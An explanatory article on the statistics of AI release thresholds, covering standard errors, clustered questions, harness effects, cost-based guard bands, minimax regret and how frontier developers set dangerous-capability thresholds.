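# Setting AI deployment thresholds from noisy evaluation scores, and what shrinkage contributes

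## Benchmark scores, release thresholds and the noise between them

An evaluation threshold is a test score at which a developer changes how it treats an AI model. Before releasing a model, the developer runs it on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme) and compares the percentage it gets right with a threshold chosen beforehand. The developer releases the model if the score is on the acceptable side of the threshold, and otherwise holds it back, restricts who may use it, or adds safeguards first. The score is only an estimate, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions, many models answer the same question differently on different tries, and a second benchmark of the same kind would give a somewhat different score.

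Suppose a developer tests a model on 233 questions and sets the release threshold at 70%. The model answers 168 correctly, or 72%. Five more wrong answers would have put it below the threshold. What can the developer conclude from this score?

The *true score* (θ) is the score the model would get on unlimited questions of the same kind under the same test conditions, which nobody can observe. The *observed score* (x) is the 72% that the developer measured. The *threshold* (T) is the true score at which the right decision changes, here 70%. The *observed-score bar* is the measured score at which the developer changes the decision. The developer chooses this bar, and noise gives reasons to set it somewhere other than 70%.

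*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), relies on nearly the same distinction. It uses *benchmark accuracy* for performance on the questions in the benchmark and *generalized accuracy* for performance across the wider set of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's notice announcing the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A release decision nearly always concerns generalized accuracy, since users will not ask the benchmark's own questions.

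### Two kinds of threshold

A model must exceed a *minimum-quality threshold*, such as a required accuracy in summarising medical records, before it is released. It must stay below a *dangerous-capability threshold*, such as a score limit on a test of hacking into computer networks, to be released without extra safeguards. If the threshold is 70%, a score of 72% therefore favours release in the first case and counts against it in the second.

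In both settings the developer can mistakenly release a model whose true score rules out release (a *false release*) or hold back a model whose true score permits it (a *false hold*).

Suppose that chance typically moves the observed score by 3 points, a figure derived below. A model with a true score of 68% then has about a one-in-four chance of scoring 70% or more, which is a false release under a minimum-quality threshold. To guard against this, the developer has to raise the cutoff. At 75%, a model whose true score is exactly 70% passes about one time in twenty. Under a dangerous-capability threshold, the concern is that a model with a true score of 72% will score below 70%, which also has about a one-in-four chance. The developer then has to lower the cutoff to 65% for the same one-in-twenty protection.

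A developer who adopted those bars would hold the 72% model in both settings, because 72% is below the 75% minimum and above the 65% maximum. The bars would also cause more false holds. An adequate model with a true score of 73% fails a 75% bar three times in four. How many false holds a developer should accept depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Scientists usually announce an effect only when chance is an unlikely explanation for it. This convention does no harm when the threshold is for minimum quality, because the developer then has to show that the model is good enough. It causes problems when the threshold is for a dangerous capability. A developer who declares the 70% threshold crossed only when the score exceeds it by more than chance would explain has in effect raised the threshold to about 75%, and a model whose true score is 75% will score below that half the time.

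### Where the 3 points come from

Count each correct answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. If the model has probability p of answering a randomly drawn question correctly, the variance of a single answer is p(1−p). The variance of a sum of n independent answers is n times as large. Dividing the sum by n to get an average divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1−p)/n. The *standard error* (σ), the typical size of the random error in the score, is the square root:

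σ = √(p(1−p)/n)

With p = 0.70 and n = 233, the standard error is √(0.21/233) = 0.030, or 3 points. In practice p is unknown, so the evaluator uses the observed score instead. This hardly matters here, since an observed score of 72% gives 2.9 points.

The formula is a special case of the framework in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The score is then an estimate of a skill, and its 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the invented model, the interval runs from 66% to 78%. The threshold lies well inside it, and the developer cannot rule out a true score of 67% or 77% from the test alone.

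Precision is expensive, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Halving it to 1.5 points takes 932 questions, and getting it down to 1 point takes 2,100. Even very large tests leave close neighbours unresolved. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published accuracies of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark of 14,042 questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not statistically significant. The reanalysis had only the overall accuracies to work from, so three is an upper limit; question-by-question data could only have reduced it. (Picking the top of such a ranking brings a further error, since the winner is partly the luckiest.)

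The 3 points come from two sources of chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions, and *prediction noise*, which comes from variation in the model's answers to a given question. The binomial formula covers both when the model answers each of n independent questions once. It no longer does if the questions come in related groups, or if the evaluator asks the same question several times and counts the answers as separate evidence.

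### Related questions

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text, one sum translated into ten languages, or a template filled in with different numbers. A model that misreads the passage will tend to miss all the questions about it. Related questions carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so the simple formula underestimates the error.

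Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*, a technique from the social sciences. It starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

σ²(clustered) = σ² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the marks on two different questions from one cluster, s̄ is the overall score, and the sum runs over all such ordered pairs. If the marks within a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. If they always agree, each cluster counts as a single observation. On results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correction raised the standard error by a factor of 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H, 1.88 on the multilingual mathematics test MGSM and 3.05 on DROP, another reading test.

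An evaluator can estimate in advance how much clustering reduces precision by calculating the *design effect*, 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the average number of questions in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between marks in the same cluster. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. Even a weak correlation matters. With ρ = 0.1, clusters of 10 give a design effect of 1.9 and clusters of 25 give 3.4 (*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, 2026). If the 233 questions in the invented test came in clusters of about ten with that correlation, the effective sample size would be about 123. The standard error would be 4.1 points, and the interval around 72% would run from 64% to 80%.

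*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, shows how much correlation between questions can widen a confidence interval. Its questions are variants of a much smaller set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule, and scores on questions from the same rule correlate at about 0.9. The design effect is roughly 40, so the benchmark is equivalent to about 130 independent questions. For a model with 75% accuracy, the half-width of the 95% interval grows from 1.2 points to 7.5 once this correlation is included, which is too wide to separate three leading models that score within a point of one another.

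Software can now do this arithmetic. Chandrahas's evalci library repeatedly resamples whole clusters to estimate how much the score varies. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a package that takes a spreadsheet of scores and returns intervals and a list of statistical ties. But corrections made after the evaluation need enough clusters to work well. Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. Over repeated draws, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. With 10 templates, nominal 95% intervals that ignored the clustering contained the right value 51% of the time, and resampling whole templates raised that only to 85%.

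Qiu's better remedy was to estimate ρ from a small pilot or earlier models' results, rather than from the test itself, and widen the interval accordingly. Coverage on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic samples was then between 93% and 98%. The correction worked less well for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The problem was less severe on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software repairs from 12 code repositories, where taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

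### Repeated answers

An evaluator who cannot add new questions can reduce noise by having the model answer each existing question K times and averaging the marks. This divides the variance from prediction noise by K but leaves the variance from data noise unchanged. Miller works through a case where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Two answers per question cut the total variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

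Pooling repeated answers to the same questions understates the standard error. Ten answers to each of 233 questions make 2,330 answers, and using n = 2,330 in the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.95 points. If data noise makes up a third of the variance, as in Miller's case, the correct figure is 1.9 points. A developer who pooled the answers would believe that a score of 72% was two standard errors above the threshold when it was only one above. Averaging the ten answers to each question first, and then computing the standard error across questions, avoids this mistake.

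Prediction noise is considerable in tests of *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. These figures come from repeated runs on the same 500 tasks, so they exclude noise from the choice of tasks. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get a steadier score, since that changes the behaviour under test and may turn prediction noise into data noise, and repeating the test reduces only prediction noise.

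### Small tests and scores near zero

Intervals of the form "score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" rely on the central limit theorem, which makes averages of many independent observations roughly normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators should not rely on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. With small samples of clustered questions, intervals based on Miller's corrected standard errors also contained it too rarely, and only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters gave the right coverage.

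The failure is clearest for scores near 0% or 100%. Suppose a model fails all 20 tasks in a test of a dangerous skill. The binomial formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the developer knew for certain that the model lacked the skill. The Wilson interval, an old alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 16%.

The warning matters little for the invented test, because a score of 72% is far from both 0% and 100%, and 233 questions are enough if they are independent. The Wilson interval is 66.0% to 77.5%, and the normal formula gives 66.3% to 77.9%. The running example can therefore keep assuming normal errors, though that assumption fails for a dangerous-capability test with a few dozen tasks and hardly any successes.

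When successes are rare, evaluators also need to be careful about when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating questions once the interval around the estimate is narrow enough. In nine trial settings, it cut the number of planned attempts by between 57% and 97% with little change in the scores. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, the program treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so testing continues longer. None of the nine settings had a success rate that low, and Pilditch checked this safeguard separately.

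### Errors that more questions do not reduce

The error discussed so far is random and would average out over enough questions. *Systematic error* pushes the score the same way every time. If its size is b, the typical total error is √(σ² + b²), which is 5.8 points when σ = 3 and b = 5. Using a hundred times as many questions would cut σ to 0.3 but the total only to 5.0. Worse, the published interval would then be very narrow but still centred about 5 points from the true value.

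A score comes out too low when *elicitation* is weak, meaning that the evaluator's prompts, tools or time limits fail to bring out what the model can do. Faulty test items usually lower scores too, as when the marking rejects correct answers. *Contamination* raises scores, because a model trained on the test questions does better on them than it would on comparable new ones. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that a NIST testing programme announced in July 2026 keeps its datasets hidden from developers for this reason.

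Weak elicitation makes false holds more likely under a minimum-quality threshold and false releases more likely under a dangerous-capability threshold. Contamination has the opposite effects. A developer who knows only that the test is biased therefore doesn't know whether to raise or lower the threshold.

Then there is the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test, passes it each task, and determines what it can remember and which tools it can use. In September 2026 the ARC Prize foundation published two sets of scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Under the foundation's Standard harness, the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's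 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for each setting of reasoning effort, which governs how much the model deliberates:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores differ by 37 points, more than twelve times the standard error of the invented test. The gap is still 36 points at maximum effort on both harnesses, so the effort setting does not explain it.

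OpenAI had already described the mechanism in July, with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew long, so the model had to work out each game afresh. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its models, but the foundation's own runs of Astra are consistent with this result.

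Astra's two scores estimate different true scores, because a true score depends on the test conditions and each score was obtained under different ones. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through a common interface, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model does with the features its maker built for it. The mistake is to compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how such a comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness.

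Evaluations for a release decision should match the conditions in which people will use the model. For a dangerous capability, those conditions should include the best set-up a determined user could put together. If 70% had been a dangerous-capability threshold on this test, an evaluator using only the Standard harness would have concluded that Astra was safely below it.

Harness effects also vary by model, so an evaluator cannot correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 73.9% with a harness called Terminus 2 and 65.8% with Google's own Gemini CLI, so it would pass a 70% threshold only with Terminus 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores practically the same with both harnesses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scores higher with Anthropic's own harness than with Terminus 2, at 68.9% and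 66.1%.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that machine configuration can move scores on coding benchmarks by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used that work to reset the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, and had fewer time-outs and errors as a result. Many of the remaining errors are refusals by the model. Counting a refusal as a failure may be fair in a test of usefulness, but in a test of dangerous skill it can hide an ability that a differently worded request would bring out. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports that the same revision removed eight of the 74 tasks and altered 20. With 66 tasks left, the binomial standard error of a 70% score is 5.6 points, so a current benchmark can have substantial random error as well as a history of systematic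 error.

Repeating the same test cannot reveal a systematic error, but evaluators can sometimes find one by switching to another harness, using a new set of hidden questions, or manually checking the items that strong models miss.

### What the developer knew before the test

Suppose the invented test has no systematic error and its random error is 3 points. The developer also knows that the true scores of comparable models (similar in size and training) average 60%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. This distribution of true scores, which the developer expects before testing the model, is the *prior*.

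The average and spread of comparable models' true scores affect how to interpret the 72%. A model with a true score of 69% and a model with a true score of 75% are equally likely to score 72%, since each is 3 points away. But if comparable models follow a normal distribution with that average and spread, there are about seven near 69% for every one near 75%. A model that scores 72% is therefore more likely to have a true score below 72% than above it, and the best guess at its true score is also below 72%. Shrinkage determines how far below by moving the estimate from the observed score toward a reference value.

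Evaluators disagree about how much of this information to use. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every true score from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test. On the invented test, this moves the estimate only from 72.1% to 71.9%. They accept that a more informative prior can give tighter intervals, but object that the information needed to set one is often missing or unreliable, and that an arbitrary choice introduces bias. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Don't Pass@k*, and suggest basing the prior on a close relative of the model, such as an older version or, for a specialised model, its base model.

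Both positions are partly right, as the invented case shows. The seven-to-one ratio depends on the group average being 60%. If the model belongs to a stronger generation that averages 75%, the developer has compared it with the wrong group. Models near 75% then outnumber those near 69% by about five to three, and the best guess is above 72%.

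## Setting the threshold from the costs of the two errors

When a model scores 72% against a threshold of 70%, the developer has to weigh the harm of a false release against the harm of a false hold, as well as the score, before deciding whether to release it. Data on comparable models would also be informative, but suppose for now that the developer has no such data or does not trust it, so the only evidence is the score and its standard error of 3 points.

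Start with a minimum-quality threshold. Let q be the probability, given the observed score, that the true score is below T. Let R be the cost of a false release and H the cost of a false hold, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. Releasing the model is a mistake with probability q, so its expected cost is qR. Holding it is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is (1 − q)H. Release is at least as cheap when

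qR ≤ (1 − q)H

and collecting the terms in q gives

q ≤ α, where α = H / (R + H)

Decision theorists call this a Bayes rule because it minimizes the expected cost given the evidence. α depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the costs are equal, α is 50%, and the developer releases any model that is more likely adequate than not. If a false release costs 19 times as much as a false hold, α is 1/20, or 5%.

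For a dangerous-capability threshold, q is the probability that the true score is above T, and the rest of the derivation is the same.

### The bar with no prior information

To turn α into a bar on the observed score, the developer needs a probability distribution for the true score. With no prior information, the usual choice is to treat every true score as equally likely before the test. After the test, the developer's uncertainty is then a normal distribution centred on the observed score, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The probability that the true score is below the threshold is

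q = Φ((T − x)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. For a score of 72%, q = Φ(−0.67), which is about 25%. With a cost ratio of 19, releasing this model has an expected cost of 4.8 false holds (0.25 × 19) and holding it has an expected cost of 0.75. The developer should hold it.

The bar is the score at which q equals α:

x = T + zσ

where z is the number of standard errors that leaves a probability of α in the tail. For α = 5%, z is 1.645 and the bar is 70 + 1.645 × 3 = 74.9%. The model needed 175 correct answers out of 233 and got 168. For a dangerous capability the developer subtracts the margin instead, and clears the model only if it scores below 65.1%, which means 151 correct answers or fewer.

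| Cost of a false release, in false holds | α | z | Minimum quality: release at or above | Dangerous capability: release at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.84 | 72.5% | 67.5% |
| 9 | 10% | 1.28 | 73.8% | 66.2% |
| 19 | 5% | 1.645 | 74.9% | 65.1% |
| 99 | 1% | 2.33 | 77.0% | 63.0% |

The bar moves slowly as the cost ratio changes, which helps because nobody can estimate the ratio precisely. A developer who knows only that the ratio is between 10 and 40 can still place the minimum-quality bar between 74.0% and 75.9%. Very large ratios are harder to handle. At 10,000 to 1, the developer would clear a model of a dangerous capability only if it scored below 58.8%. That figure depends on the normal curve being accurate almost four standard errors from its centre, and there is little reason to believe it is for a test of 233 questions.

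The same calculation can be run in reverse to infer how a developer weighs the two errors. A developer who releases the 72% model is acting as if a false release is at most about three times as bad as a false hold, because the odds that the model is adequate are about three to one. A developer who sets the threshold at 70% is acting as if the two errors are equally bad.

The derivation assumes that every false release is equally harmful, whether the true score is 69.9% or 50%. This suits a contractual limit, where any shortfall is a breach. In other cases the harm may grow with the shortfall, and the benefit lost through a false hold may grow with the margin by which the model exceeds the threshold. A model just below the threshold then does little harm, so the bar can be lower. If each point of shortfall does 19 times as much harm as each point of lost surplus, the bar is 73.4%, which the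 72% model still fails to meet. At a score of 73.4%, the expected surplus is 3.6 points and the expected shortfall is 0.19, a ratio of 19.

### A model exactly at the threshold

Suppose the developer ignores the costs and sets the bar at T. A model with a true score of exactly 70% then passes about half the time, because the random error is as likely to be positive as negative. A longer test narrows the spread of observed scores but leaves it centred on 70%, so the model still passes about half the time.

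Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, prove a general version of this result for factory approvals. In the notation used here, the probability of passing is approximately

Φ(√n (θ − T)/s)

where s is the standard deviation of a single observation, about 46 points for an answer marked 0 or 100. When θ equals T, the expression in brackets is zero for every n, and Φ(0) is one half.

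More questions reduce the probability of a wrong decision when a model's true score is away from the threshold. With a threshold of 70% and a standard error of 3 points, that probability is 50% for a model exactly at the threshold. It falls to 37% for a model one point away on either side, 25% at two points, 16% at three and 5% at five. With 932 questions, the standard error is 1.5 points. The probability is still 50% at the threshold, but it falls to 25% at one point away, 9% at two and 2% at three.

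With the bar raised to 74.9%, a model whose true score is exactly 74.9% still has an even chance of passing. A model whose true score is just above 70% now fails nineteen times in twenty, but at a cost ratio of 19 the drop in false releases outweighs the added false rejections.

### Guard bands

Measurement scientists have standard terms for this problem. *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012) reproduces JCGM 106, an international guide to deciding whether a measured item meets a requirement. The threshold corresponds to the guide's *tolerance limit*, which applies to the item's true value, and the observed-score bar corresponds to its *acceptance limit*, which applies to the measured value. The interval between the two limits is the *guard band*, which is 4.9 points wide in the invented example.

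The guide names the two mistakes after the party each usually harms. *Consumer's risk* is the probability of accepting an item that does not conform, and *producer's risk* is the probability of rejecting one that does. Each risk can be specific, for one item given its measured value, or global, for an item drawn at random from the process's output. If the developer released the 72% model, the specific consumer's risk would be 25%. The global risk also depends on how many models have true scores near the threshold. If few do, mistakes will be rare wherever the developer sets the bar.

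One of the three policies OIML describes is *simple acceptance*, also known as shared risk. The two limits coincide under this policy, and an item measured right at the limit has about a 50% chance of being on the wrong side. The parties usually agree in advance on how uncertain the measurement may be. In one rule for verifying measuring instruments, twice the standard error must be no more than a third of the permitted error.

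Under *guarded acceptance*, the acceptance limit is stricter than the tolerance limit, as with the 74.9% bar. Under *guarded rejection*, it is more lenient, so the inspector rejects an item only on strong evidence. The guide's example is a police radar with a standard error of 2% on a road with a speed limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. The cost rule implies that they treat a wrongful ticket as 999 times worse than a missed offender. That may be right for speeding tickets, but the same policy for a dangerous-capability threshold would treat wrongly restricting a safe model as far worse than wrongly releasing a dangerous one.

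Choosing a default guard band also implies a cost ratio. ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking manufactured parts, used to set the band at two standard errors, which limits the probability of accepting a bad part to 2.3%. On the invented test, this gives a bar of 76% and implies a cost ratio of about 43. ISO (2017) replaced that default with a 95% probability of conformity, which gives a bar of 74.9% and a ratio of 19. The standard also defines an *uncertainty zone* around the limit, where a measurement can't verify either conformity or nonconformity. On the invented test, this zone runs from 65.1% to 74.9% and includes the 72% model.

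A developer with a score in that zone can still collect more evidence. If a test of 2,100 questions had also given 72%, the standard error would have been 1 point and the bar 71.6%, so the model would have passed. Whether the extra questions are worth paying for depends on how serious the mistakes they would prevent are. OIML also assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic error it knows of. A guard band of 4.9 points would not protect against a harness effect of 37 points.

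### Evidence from factory approvals

Manufacturers use similar thresholds when they approve a production process. They usually measure how comfortably the process keeps its output within the specification limits with a capability index, Cpk, which is the distance from the average measurement to the nearer limit, divided by three standard deviations. A common requirement is a Cpk of at least 1.33, which means the nearer limit is at least four standard deviations from the average. Engineers often estimate the index from only 20 to 50 parts.

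Jiang and Yang measured how often this noise changes the decision in practice. They took 880 dimensions of manufactured products, each measured on 32 parts, and resampled each set of measurements 5,000 times. Most dimensions were so far from 1.33 that the decision almost never changed. But 7.8% of them got the opposite decision in more than 20% of the resamples, and 4.8% did in more than 30%. A manufacturer testing 32 parts would have to raise the threshold from 1.33 to 1.62 to keep the chance of approving a process whose true value is exactly 1.33 to 5%.

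Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, derive the bar from the cost ratio as above. They also point out that the result matches the familiar rule of approving a process only if the lower end of a one-sided confidence interval clears the limit. For the 72% model, the lower end of the one-sided 95% interval is 67.1%, so the model fails. An organisation that requires 95% confidence is implicitly choosing a cost ratio of 19.

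The paper suggests a ratio of 20 or more for safety-critical parts in cars, aircraft and medical devices, 5 to 10 for mass-market consumer products, and close to 1 for cosmetic features. These ratios are judgements, and it offers no cost data to support them.

Jiang and Yang applied the rule to 880 dimensions, using a cost ratio of 20. Sixty-five of the 396 dimensions that had passed at 1.33 now failed, and none that had failed now passed. Nearly all the dimensions that changed were close to the limit. Jiang and Yang estimated that the rule cut total expected cost by 65% for dimensions with roughly normal measurements and by 78% for the others. These savings are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody knew which dimensions were truly adequate, so the costs were calculated from the same estimated failure probabilities that the rule uses to decide. The rule minimises expected cost under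 those probabilities, so it was bound to do well on this measure. The reclassifications show how many decisions the cost ratio affects, but not how many of the changes were right.

The probability q can be wrong, for instance when the measurements are skewed or the instrument is unreliable. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, start from the normal formula and train a model to correct it using other features of the process. They still use the cost rule to make the decision. Their real factory data also lacked an independent record of which processes were adequate, and they trained the model partly on probabilities estimated from the same measurements.

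### When the harm is rare

Some dangerous-capability tests count how often a model produces a harmful output, and the acceptable rate may be far below 1%. The normal approximation fails when so few harmful outputs are likely, but the cost rule still applies. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* works out how many trials a developer needs if none of them produces harm.

Kaur compares two possibilities: the model has an elevated harm rate p, or it has an acceptable rate, here half as large. The probability of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − p/2)ⁿ in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*:

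Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds of an elevated rate before the test by Λ gives the odds afterwards. If deploying an unsafe model costs L times as much as an unnecessary delay, the developer should deploy when the odds of an elevated rate are at most 1 to L. This is the earlier condition q ≤ 1/(1 + L), written in odds. If the odds before the test were O, the developer therefore needs

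Λ ≤ 1/(L × O)

With L = 100 and even odds before the test, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 harmless trials if the elevated rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. For a rate of 1 in 100,000 the number is 921,028, well beyond the 100,000 trials that Kaur takes as a practical maximum. The developer then needs another kind of evidence, because no benchmark of this type and of practical size could justify release.

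The number of trials required depends far more on the harm rate than on the cost ratio L. A harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many trials, while raising L from 100 to 1,000 at a 1% harm rate only increases the number from 915 to 1,372. The number also depends on what harm rate counts as acceptable. If the alternative to a 1% rate were zero instead of 0.5%, 459 trials would be enough.

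A test as short as the one in the hypothetical example would leave much uncertainty about the harm rate. After 233 harmless trials, the probability that the harm rate is at an elevated level of 1% falls from 50% to 24%. If the elevated rate is 0.1% instead, its probability falls only to 47%.

These sample sizes assume that the trials are approximately independent. Results from prompts written from the same template are correlated, which makes a clean result by luck more likely. If the design effect is 1.9, as in the earlier example of clusters of ten, the developer would need about 1,740 prompts instead of 915. Kaur treats this kind of adjustment as a rough approximation and prefers a model that represents the correlation directly.

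A test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones can replace hundreds of prompts. Suppose a team of skilled testers would get a harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. Each failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Three independent failures bring the likelihood ratio below 0.01, which took 915 prompts in the earlier case. These rates are illustrative. The developer would have to measure the 90% rate on a model known to be unsafe, and laboratories seldom report such a figure. If the team also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failed attempt would be very weak evidence that the model is acceptable.

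The unit of evidence here is the whole campaign. A tester who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. Counting those prompts as a hundred trials would greatly overstate the evidence for safety.

### Minimax regret

The 74.9% bar relied on treating every true score as equally likely before the test. That is still a prior, and a strange one, since few people would think a true score of 5% as plausible as one of 65%. Some economists prefer a rule that needs no prior. They choose the rule with the smallest worst-case expected *regret*, where regret is the value lost compared with the best decision had the truth been known.

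Charles Manski applied this criterion, *minimax regret*, to the choice between medical or social treatments in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004). Minimax regret is less cautious than guarding only against the worst outcome, because it also counts the benefit lost when a good model stays unreleased. A developer who cared only about the worst outcome would withhold every model regardless of its score, and would have no reason to run the test.

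For the invented test, suppose first that each kind of mistake has a fixed cost. If the bar is z standard errors above T, the worst false release involves a model just below the threshold. It passes with probability 1 − Φ(z), so the expected regret is R(1 − Φ(z)). The worst false hold involves a model exactly at the threshold, with expected regret HΦ(z). Raising the bar reduces the first and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

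R(1 − Φ(z)) = HΦ(z)

which gives 1 − Φ(z) = H/(R + H) = α. This is the same bar as before, 74.9%. The worst-case expected regret there is 0.95 of a false hold, compared with 9.5 for a bar at 70%. A developer who rejects the uniform prior therefore ends up with the same decision.

The economists usually assume that losses grow with the size of the mistake. Jörg Stoye, in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples* (2009), found that when both kinds of loss count equally, the minimax-regret rule is often close to choosing whichever option did better in the data. For the invented test, that means a threshold of 70%, so the 72% model passes. Aleksey Tetenov allowed the two losses to have different weights in *Statistical Treatment Choice Based on Asymmetric Minimax Regret Criteria* (2012).

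With a weight of 19 on each point of shortfall, the bar on the invented test is 73.2% for minimum quality and 66.8% for a dangerous capability. The worst cases under the minimum-quality bar are a model with a true score of about 68.5% that passes and one with a true score of about 73.5% that fails. With losses counted this way, a 74.9% bar would make sense only if a point of shortfall mattered about 100 times as much as a point of lost surplus. So a developer who adopts the conventional 5% error rate may be far more cautious than intended.

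On this test, a uniform prior and minimax regret give nearly the same bar. The two bars are identical when costs are fixed and differ by 0.2 points when costs grow with the size of the mistake. Switching between those two kinds of cost moves the bar by at least 1.5 points, so a developer without prior information should spend more effort on deciding which kind applies than on choosing between the two methods.

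A developer who has reliable information about comparable models loses the benefit of that information by using minimax regret. The rule guards equally against its two worst cases, models near 68.5% and models near 73.5%, even though the first are more than four times as common in a group that averages 60% with a standard deviation of 6 points.

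## How frontier developers treat uncertain scores near a capability threshold

The invented example has an exact threshold of 70%, but the leading AI companies first define their dangerous-capability thresholds in words. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a *safety framework*, in which they describe capabilities dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards and commit to applying those safeguards once a model has the capabilities. Each company then has to choose tests as proxies for the described capabilities, set a numerical threshold for each test, and decide what to do when a score is close to the threshold or the tests give conflicting results.

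### From a description to a number

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI believes practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it tests how well a model troubleshoots experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for four such tests. Each has an "indicative threshold" based on human experts' scores, usually the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

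| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refuses some questions on dangerous subjects, so the last column gives an upper bound by counting every refusal as a success. On the tacit-knowledge test, this moves Astra from 17 points below the threshold to 10 points above it. Random error on 60 questions is only about 5 points, so the treatment of refusals affects the result far more than chance does.

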